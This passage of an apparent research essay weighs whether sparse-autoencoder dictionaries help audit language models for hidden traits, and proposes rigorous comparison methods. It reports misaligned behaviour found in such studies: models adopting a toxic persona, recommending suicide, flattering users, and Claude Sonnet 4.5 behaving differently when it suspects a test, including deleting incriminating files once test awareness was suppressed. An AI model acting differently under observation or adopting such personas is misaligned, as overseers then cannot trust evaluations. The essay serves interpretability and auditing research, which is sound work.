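Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 questions gave them an unfair advantage, because an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have such questions. They therefore repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell out of the top 1,000.

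This part of the study is the most like discovery, and its result is encouraging. An auditor who read the top 100 labels out of 2.1 million would have seen all four. But many of the training examples were absurdly bad advice, so an auditor might have thought a label like "sarcastic advice" described the data rather than a problem with the model. Wang and colleagues also say they don't know how well the second step, finding the features that cause harm, would work without questions that bring out the behavior.

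Features might also provide an early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Such a warning could be very useful, but the researchers already knew which feature to watch. An auditor could monitor a direction found by a simpler method in the same way.

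The original search also missed part of the explanation because it ranked only features that had increased. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features that had decreased most. Reactivating some of these also made the misaligned models behave better.

### The same effect by subtraction

At about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment without a dictionary in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to a normal chat model made it misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model reversed the misalignment. A vector from one model also worked on others trained on different data.

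*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the vectors from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, and that removing one of them lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Plain subtraction therefore controlled the behavior about as well as the best dictionary features did.

Whether it finds the same direction is harder to say, because Soligo and colleagues worked with Qwen, and vectors from different models can't be compared directly. They also warn that a single direction doesn't fully explain the misalignment. When they produced misalignment with a minimal fine-tune, the learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their main vector, although the two had similar effects later in the network.

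Dictionaries have since been tested on similar models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder to give more weight to differences between the original and fine-tuned models. On ten model organisms, including misaligned ones, their method did better than earlier SAE methods and about as well as methods without a dictionary, such as average differences. One of its strongest features again looked like a toxic persona and was associated with passages about role-play and manipulation.

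The dictionary mainly contributed the explanation. Subtraction produces an unlabeled vector that may include more than misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds such a vector from 50 pairs of answers and warns that it may also reflect differences in content or style. The SAE, by contrast, came with thousands of passages that showed what each feature responds to, and these suggested that the model was playing a character.

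Researchers could also have reached that explanation by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, to give bad advice and insecure code. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or characters from well-known jailbreaks, so anyone who read it could have guessed that the model was adopting a character. GPT-4o itself doesn't write down its reasoning. Wang and colleagues, who tried both SAEs and simpler methods for finding directions, say they made faster progress with SAEs, but they didn't measure the difference.

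### What a model knows about its own knowledge

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model can tell whether it knows something. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each SAE feature fired on the last token of known and unknown names.

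They looked for features that worked for all four kinds of entity, so they scored each feature by its worst result:

$$\text{score}_i = \min_{t}\left(f_{i,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{i,t}^{\text{known}}\right)$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is the share of names of type $t$ on which feature $i$ fires. The best feature for unknown names fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and a matching feature for known names fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

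The features also affect whether the model answers. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities, and steering with the feature for unknown names raised refusals to almost 100 percent. The same steering made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, steering with the feature for known names made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

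Because the SAE was trained on the base model, before any training to refuse, the result suggests that the model could already recognize familiar names and that chat training connected this ability to refusal. Steering toward "unknown" also makes later parts of the network attend less to the name, so they retrieve fewer facts about it.

However, the study is weak evidence for dictionary search. The researchers ranked every feature, but they had already decided to look for a difference between known and unknown entities and had labelled the examples accordingly. They also cite earlier work in which probes on a name's activations predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about the named entity. They could have used the same labels to train a probe or subtract average activations, but their steering comparisons used only random features and random vectors. The study shows that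 a dictionary can find a meaningful internal signal, but not that the dictionary was needed.

### Claude's awareness of being tested

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is one of the most detailed accounts of dictionary search on a commercial model. The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version from its training and ranked features by how much their activity had increased on several safety tests. Many of these tests were "honeypots", invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence.

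A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had the largest increase on two of the four honeypot tests, the third largest on another and the fifth largest on the last. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten largest increases on some tests. On one test, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

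Anthropic published the top ten features for each test, and the lists show how much an auditor would have had to ignore. One list included features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all the features that increased most concerned the format of conversations. The researchers had also replaced the automatic labels of the four features they found most interesting, so those labels were partly written by people who knew what they were investigating.

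Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, rather than the dictionary, revealed its awareness of being tested. On one set of 100 honeypots, the model said more than 80 percent of the time that it seemed to be in a test. The dictionary provided evidence that this awareness had grown during training and affected the model's behavior.

To test that effect, the researchers suppressed ten SAE features and four vectors made without a dictionary. They made one of these vectors by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". Without suppression, the model never misbehaved on the 100 honeypots. Suppressing each of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehavior, to 9 percent at most. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned testing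 and produced no misbehavior.

The card's most striking example came from one of the simple vectors. The model had refused to delete incriminating files and had not mentioned a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector for being tested, the model deleted the files. Some of the SAE features had been chosen because they resembled the simple vectors. So once the researchers suspected test awareness, they could get usable directions from a few pairs of sentences.

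The features were much less useful for explaining individual answers. In 1,000 answers from the earlier version, they predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation.

The same card describes a cheaper way to compare two models, which exaggerates the differences in their next-token scores:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

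Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and larger values make the result differ more from the old one. The amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier. It was also blunter, and sometimes answered users' factual mistakes by offering them "a reality check". This method doesn't need a dictionary, and an auditor can read the results as ordinary text.

### From dictionaries to descriptions

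For its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features, and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an answer. That May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations directly into text. One reason it gives is that the outputs of tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves" and still need interpretation.

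These autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations, but through a written description instead of a list of features. Anthropic reports that they revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and that other methods supported this finding. In Anthropic's tests, agents using the autoencoders also did better than the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These results suggest that other ways of reading activations are taking over some of the work intended for dictionaries.

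Dictionaries still have some uses. According to *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company monitored samples from the model's training using SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists other feature labels, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A dictionary suits this kind of scanning, but somebody chose the concepts beforehand, so this is an example of detection rather than discovery.

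### How people first noticed the traits

GPT-4o's flattery is the best-known example of an unexpected trait in a commercial model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model so flattering that users complained within days, and the company withdrew it. OpenAI said that some testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Sycophancy was already a familiar fault, so a simple test for it might have caught the problem. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's diff tool would have caught it too, because they don't have GPT-4o's weights.

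Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to answer every request and uses internally. On the 44 questions, 7 percent of its answers counted as misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked how to handle an ordinary problem. The researchers hadn't known about this behavior and found it by sampling answers, although their study was mainly about a dictionary.

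These are the routes by which people first noticed five of the traits:

| Trait | What first revealed it | What reading activations added |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o (2025) | Sampled answers | An explanation and a possible early warning |
| Suicide recommendations from helpful-only GPT-4o (2025) | Sampled answers | No part in the discovery |
| Flattery in GPT-4o (2025) | Conversations with users | No part in the discovery |
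| Awareness of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | The model's own remarks | Evidence of an effect on behavior |
| Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Written descriptions of activations | The discovery itself |

In the first four cases, the trait was visible in the model's answers. The last case is the best example of a trait found only through the model's activations, but the researchers didn't use a sparse dictionary to find it. They also had good reason to look for test awareness, because they had already found it in an earlier Claude model.

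### Searches that nobody reports

Published cases, such as the discovery of a toxic persona, make dictionary search look more successful than it is, because searches that find nothing usually don't lead to a paper. A team that reads 200 labels and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no unusual traits or the dictionary missed them, so it has little to report.

This effect can be large. Suppose that one search in ten finds an important trait, and that researchers publish 80 percent of successful searches but only 5 percent of empty ones. The share of successes among published searches is then

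$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

If half of all searches succeeded, 94% of the published ones would be successes. A reader who sees mostly successes can't easily tell whether a method works half the time or a tenth of the time. The publication rates used here are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Researchers have published many negative results about SAEs, but mostly from experiments with a measurable score, such as detecting harmful intent. A failed open-ended search has no comparable score.

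Researchers also select among features within a study. OpenAI's researchers narrowed 1,000 features to ten and focused on one, and Anthropic's picked four from several long lists. That is a reasonable way to investigate a model, and both teams tested their choices by steering. But researchers are more likely to report a striking feature than a dozen labels that led nowhere, so readers can't tell how much time an auditor would spend on false leads. Companies also decide which findings to put in their system cards.

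*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports early results from a project that began before its researchers knew of OpenAI's similar work and stopped when they learned of it. They found related features in Llama and Qwen, and this independent replication makes it unlikely that OpenAI's result was a fluke. But both teams were searching for the cause of the same behavior, so their success doesn't show how many other traits both searches would have missed.

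The record of black-box discoveries is selective too. Millions of people talk to a popular chatbot, while only a few researchers read its features, so users have far more chances to notice something odd. A trait that never appears in the chatbot's answers will not become well known unless somebody finds it by other means. People first noticed most famous traits in conversation, but these selection effects make that weak evidence that dictionaries would find nothing new.

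## What a fair comparison would require

Published cases can't show how often dictionary search beats the alternatives, but an experiment could if the researchers fixed the budget, the rival methods and the definition of success before the search began. Several recent experiments have met some of these conditions.

### Calculating counterfactual advantage

Suppose an auditor already has a set of tools $K$ and a budget $c$ for improving an audit. Let $V(K + D, c)$ be the number of verified traits the auditor finds after spending the budget on a dictionary $D$. Let $V(K + B, c)$ be the number after spending it on an alternative $B$, which may simply be more use of the tools in $K$. The counterfactual advantage of the dictionary is

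$$A = V(K + D, c) - \max_B V(K + B, c)$$

This is stricter than counting the traits that only the dictionary finds. In the invented example where dictionary search found six true traits and a sweep found seven, with five in common, the dictionary found one trait that the sweep missed. But an auditor who paid for the dictionary instead of the sweep would gain that trait and lose two others, so $A = -1$. The number of unique finds shows whether a dictionary can contribute anything, but $A$ is needed to judge whether it is the best use of the money.

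The sign of the result can depend entirely on the alternative. On AuditBench's model that opposed AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 15 with scaffolded prefilling:

$$\frac{8}{16} - \frac{1}{16} \approx +44 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{8}{16} - \frac{15}{16} \approx -44 \text{ points}$$

The SAE beats chat by a large margin and loses to scaffolded prefilling by an equally large one, so a comparison with only one of them would give a result that depends on which is used.

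Even the second comparison doesn't quite match the budgets. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excludes the output of its tools. One call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 answers of up to 128 tokens each, so a second model and the target can produce as many as 12,800 uncounted tokens per call.

The counts also don't show what the SAE would add to scaffolded text completion, because no agent had both. On this model, the agent with scaffolded text completion failed in only one run in 16, so there was little room for improvement. Across all 56 models, though, it failed in 42 percent of runs, even with the best tool overall, and nobody knows how many of those failures an SAE would have prevented.

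A tool's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other tools. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compared algorithms for a route-planning puzzle. The algorithm with the lowest score on its own added the most to a combination of all the others, presumably because it did well where they failed. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem in their detection experiments by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes and measuring the change, but nobody has yet done the same for discovery.

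### The requirements

The experiments on dictionary search have had different faults, and each suggests a requirement for the next one:

| Requirement | Fault it cures |
|---|---|
| Researchers tune all tools equally | A polished tool beats a neglected one |
| Searchers don't know the trait | They recognize clues that a real auditor would overlook |
| Some traits arose in ordinary training | Narrow training makes planted traits unusually easy or hard to find |
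| Some traits rarely show in answers | Sweeps do well because every trait is in plain view |
| Researchers develop tools on different models and traits from those in the test | The tools fit the test |
| Every hypothesis goes through the same check, on new data | A method benefits from vague wording, a lenient judge or chance |
| Researchers report every search, including empty ones | Readers see mostly successes |
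| Researchers repeat the test with stronger agents | The result reflects the agent's weakness |

### Equal tuning and blind searchers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that SAEs and two other interpretability tools didn't help language models predict a target's behavior. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this result. The team varied tool calls from 2 to 10 and tokens per call from 16 to 64, and no setting changed the AUROC by more than 0.012. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

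Researchers can also give every tool the same reader, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten attributes. The rule used at most four of the attributes. Every agent saw the same ten decisions. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to new cases. Only the interpretability tool's output differed between agents.

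When the models had learned to explain their decisions honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly each attribute affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while SAE features did not reliably help. Without the control for explanations, a tool might have got credit for information the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. The agents knew all ten attributes beforehand, so the test was very different from open-ended discovery.

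A clean test would hold back whole behaviors from development, not just individual models. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that had six of the 14 behaviors in AuditBench. Because AuditBench has four models for each behavior, 24 of the 56 models in the final results had a behavior that the researchers had already used for tuning.

Blinding also takes some care. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra audited medical risk models, some of which had planted flaws. The researchers hid the code that added the flaw, removed file paths from error messages and checked that each flawed model answered in the same form as its clean counterpart. A fair comparison would also include clean models, as this audit did. If an agent audits only flawed models, it can assume there is something to find, and the researchers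 can't measure how often it raises false alarms.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) blinded only part of their experiment. For two of their four main methods, a language model that didn't know the trait read the tool's output and proposed a hypothesis, which a separate judge graded. For the other two, they skipped the hypothesis and counted how many of the tool's output tokens were relevant to the true trait. The second procedure is easier to pass because, as in AuditBench's grading, whoever reads the tool's output already knows what to look for.

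### Traits that nobody planted

Szablewski and colleagues' main experiment shows why a benchmark can't rely on one way of planting traits. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They planted each trait in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. The interpretability tools still did much better on some versions than on others, and the order varied with the trait, tool and model. The traits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real trait might arise. They were harder still to find in most models that had learned a trait by imitating another model's answers.

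Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* reports that Zhong and colleagues' original training had damaged the models' general chat ability and made their reasoning easy to distinguish from the base model's. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent recover its rule. SAEs may or may not have benefited too.

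A fair test therefore needs traits that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collect candidates by sampling 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A language model flags anything unexpected, and an agent edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

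Many of these behaviors concern a single prompt, so researchers would have to check which ones recur often enough to count as traits. The collection also favors black-box methods, because a language model found every behavior by reading answers, and each one appeared in at least 30 percent of the answers to its prompt. Tulu-3's tendency to write "I hope it is correct" would instead favor dictionary search, because researchers discovered it with a dictionary. A balanced test would use traits found by different methods.

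The test should include some traits that rarely show in ordinary answers. If a trait appears only on a subject that comes up in one prompt out of 5,000, a sweep of 1,000 prompts has an 18 percent chance of including that subject. A dictionary trained on the target's own activations might do better, but only if the model represents the trait when the subject is absent. Researchers should report results for visible and hidden traits separately, because otherwise which method wins will depend on the mix of traits they choose.

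### Checking every hypothesis in the same way

Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses from both of their methods with the same judge and the same 500 new prompts. A fair comparison would do the same, but with a judge from a different model family than the models that proposed the hypotheses, and would count two hypotheses about the same trait only once. The new prompts should also come from a different source than the original ones, or a confound in the original answers will pass the check.

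Before the agent starts investigating, Karvonen and colleagues fix a single yes-or-no question that decides whether an answer shows the behavior, so the agent can't redefine the behavior to suit its explanation. They count a proposed cause as real only if removing or changing it shifts the behavior's frequency by at least 50 points, and as false if the shift is 15 points or less.

To report empty searches, researchers mostly just need to decide to do it. Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal with SAEs, left them out of the main results and put the details in an appendix. That is much better than not reporting the attempt, although the abstract doesn't mention that they tried SAEs. A public list of planned searches, written before the first one, would make omissions easy to notice.

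### Stronger agents and plain guessing

AuditBench's agent ran on a small model and often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text completion, it never did. Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhong and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the agent's strength matters. Let $Y$ be the model's decision in a new case, $W$ the output of an interpretability tool, and $E$ everything else the agent has, including the new case, earlier decisions and any explanation from the model. For an agent that makes the best possible use of its information, the tool can raise accuracy by at most

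$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid E)}$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $E$ reveals. If it is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 points, and if it is zero, the tool can't help. A weak agent can gain more than this limit, because the tool may point out something the agent overlooked in the answers. Some auditors might value that, but the benefit should disappear as agents improve.

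A strong language model can also guess well without any tool, so a fair comparison needs a control in which the model only guesses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. One of the cases was about planning a rhyme, like the "rabbit" couplet that Peng and colleagues use as a main example. Anthropic published the couplet study in 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.5's training data.

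This result is about explaining a behavior that somebody has already noticed. An auditor who hasn't noticed anything has no description to give the model. Karvonen and colleagues agree that scanning many transcripts for oddities is a different use. Even so, when an agent gets ten guesses per audit, as in AuditBench, a fair comparison should subtract the successes the agent would get without access to the target.

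### Two ways to count the cost

Most of a dictionary's cost comes before the first audit. If $F$ is the cost of training, testing and labelling it, $v$ the additional cost of each audit and $n$ the number of audits, then

$$\text{cost per audit} = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

A fair comparison would report results for $n = 1$, which counts all the resources used to build the dictionary toward a single audit, and for a realistic larger number of audits. It would give the rival method the same budget in each case.

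Published SAE training runs used modest compute. Chanin needed about 12 hours on one H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, to train an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens. Training 16 SAEs took about 84 hours in total, but evaluating them at many points during training took 500 to 650 hours. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports about 20 days on one chip, including preliminary experiments, for a set of SAEs each trained on a billion tokens.

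Larger dictionaries need more data. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Google used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which can multiply the cost dozens of times. Labelling the features can cost thousands of dollars more, even with automated methods, according to *Group-SAE* (2024).

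Training a dictionary of 65,536 features on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly 5,000 dollars, mostly for running the model. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so 16 billion tokens require about $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. This would take about 1,600 hours on an H100, assuming it performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and costs three dollars an hour. Training the SAE itself adds only a few percent.

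Karvonen and colleagues spent about 1.90 dollars on each investigation, not counting the cost of running the target model. If the auditor uses the dictionary only once, the 5,000 dollars it costs would pay for about 2,600 such investigations. If a laboratory uses it for 100 audits, it costs 50 dollars per audit, enough for about 26 investigations. A black-box method is much more likely to beat the dictionary with 2,600 investigations than with 26.

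The cost of a dictionary can be spread over more audits if it is built for a reader model, because it then works on the answers of any other model and an auditor can use it for years. A dictionary for the target's own activations may become useless when the company trains a new base model. *Group-SAE* cites evidence that SAEs for Google's base models can also work on the chat versions, though Smith and colleagues found that an SAE trained without chat data detected harmful intent less well. The rival tools also have fixed costs, such as training an activation oracle or designing a scaffold, and the same rule should apply to them. The comparison should also count the time people spend reading labels and transcripts.

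### Separating the parts

To separate the effect of a dictionary from that of access to activations, researchers can use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. Here the factors would be a dictionary, another way to read activations (such as average differences or an activation oracle) and a language-model reader that sweeps many answers. Three factors give eight combinations. Every agent can also chat with the target, and all have the same total budget, so an agent with more tools has less to spend on each. With invented success rates, the result might look like this:

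| Other tools | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35% | 45% | +10 points |
| Other internal access | 50% | 52% | +2 points |
| Language-model reader | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Both | 65% | 67% | +2 points |

The dictionary looks valuable in the first row. Most of its contribution disappears in the second, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to activations. An auditor who already has a language-model reader would reach 66 percent by adding the dictionary and 65 percent by adding the other internal access. The dictionary therefore adds six points to the reader, but its advantage over the other internal access is only one point.

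The Shapley value summarizes the four differences in one number. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) uses it to measure how much each program contributes to a group of problem-solving programs. It averages a tool's contribution over all the orders in which somebody could assemble the set. With $D$ for the dictionary, $I$ for other internal access, $R$ for the reader and $v$ for the success rate, the value is

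$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{3}[v(D) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(DI) - v(I)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(DR) - v(R)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[v(DIR) - v(IR)]$$

or about 5.3 points in this example. The average can mislead an auditor who already has good tools. In the traveling thief study, the algorithm that added most to the full set had the lowest Shapley value, because it contributed little to smaller sets. Researchers should therefore publish all eight success rates.

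Another group of agents should get a placebo, which is a list of features from the original model presented as if it came from the target. If these agents do as well as those with the real list, the labels help only by giving agents ideas for questions.

### Estimating what every method missed

In models with natural traits, nobody knows how many there are to find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of traits. If one method finds $n_1$ verified traits, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are in both lists, the estimated total is

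$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The second method found a share $m/n_1$ of the traits that the first had found. If the methods are independent, the second should also have found about that share of all traits, so $n_2/N = m/n_1$, which gives the formula.

In an invented example, dictionary search finds 12 verified traits, a sweep finds 15, and nine are in both lists. The estimated total is $12 \times 15 / 9 = 20$. Together the methods found 18 different traits, so both missed about two. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. If only seven traits were in both lists, it would rise to about 26, and the number that both methods missed would rise to about six. The overlap also depends on how someone judges which hypotheses match. "Uses tables" and "uses more pipes and hyphens" describe the same trait, but a careless reader would count them as two.

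The bigger problem is that the methods aren't independent. Suppose a model has 40 traits, of which 20 are visible in its answers and 20 hardly ever appear. Each method finds three quarters of the visible traits and none of the others. Each list then has 15 traits, and about 11.25 are in both on average. The estimate is $15 \times 15 / 11.25 = 20$, so half of the traits are missing from it. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two methods find a given trait, the estimate is roughly

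$$N_{\text{estimated}} \approx N_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \mathrm{cov}(p, q)}$$

where the bars are averages over all traits. The covariance is positive when the same traits are hard for both methods, and the estimate is then too low. This is likely when both methods read the same answers and use the same language model, as in Kempf and colleagues' experiment, where both missed the assumption that the user was a woman. If the methods had opposite strengths, the covariance would be negative and the estimate too high.

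Researchers can reduce the error in the estimate by comparing methods that use different evidence, such as a sweep and a search of the training data. They can also test the estimate on models with planted traits, where they know how many of those traits both methods missed. Even then, they should treat the result as a minimum.

### How many traits and runs

A difference of 10 points between two tools would matter to an auditor, but detecting it takes a large experiment. Suppose one tool succeeds in 50 percent of runs and the other in 60 percent, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. If every run were independent, they would need

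$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

runs per tool. AuditBench has 896, which seems like plenty.

But 16 runs on one model are not 16 independent tests. If the dictionary has no feature for the trait, the agent may fail all 16 times for that same reason. More runs measure more precisely how well a tool finds that one trait, but not how well it finds others. Results can vary greatly between traits. When AuditBench's agent had summaries from Petri, its success rate rose by 38 points on a behavior called "defer to users" and fell by 36 points on one about animal welfare.

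Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, across traits, of the true difference between the two tools, and $k$ the number of runs per tool on each trait. If researchers test both tools on the same traits, they need about

$$J = \frac{7.85}{0.1^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{0.49}{k}\right)$$

traits. With $\tau$ at 30 points, which is an assumption, the numbers are:

| Runs per tool on each trait | Traits needed | Total runs per tool |
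|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 456 |
| 4 | 167 | 668 |
| 16 | 95 | 1,520 |
| 64 | 77 | 4,928 |
| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

The comparison needs at least 71 traits, however many runs each one gets. If $\tau$ were only 20 points, 56 traits with 16 runs each would be enough. The numbers for few runs are slightly too high because the formula overestimates the noise in single runs when an agent finds some traits almost every time and others almost never.

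If AuditBench's four models of each behavior count as one trait, it has 14 traits with 64 runs per tool on each. By the same formula, the smallest difference it can reliably detect that also generalizes to similar traits is about 23 points. Scaffolded text completion beat chat by 22.5 points, which is close to that limit. A difference of a few points between an SAE and another tool would be far too small to generalize from.

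Training a new model for each trait is expensive, so the cheapest experiment balances the number of traits against the number of runs per trait. For example, if training each model costs as much as 50 audit runs, the total cost is lowest with about 12 runs per tool on each of 103 traits.
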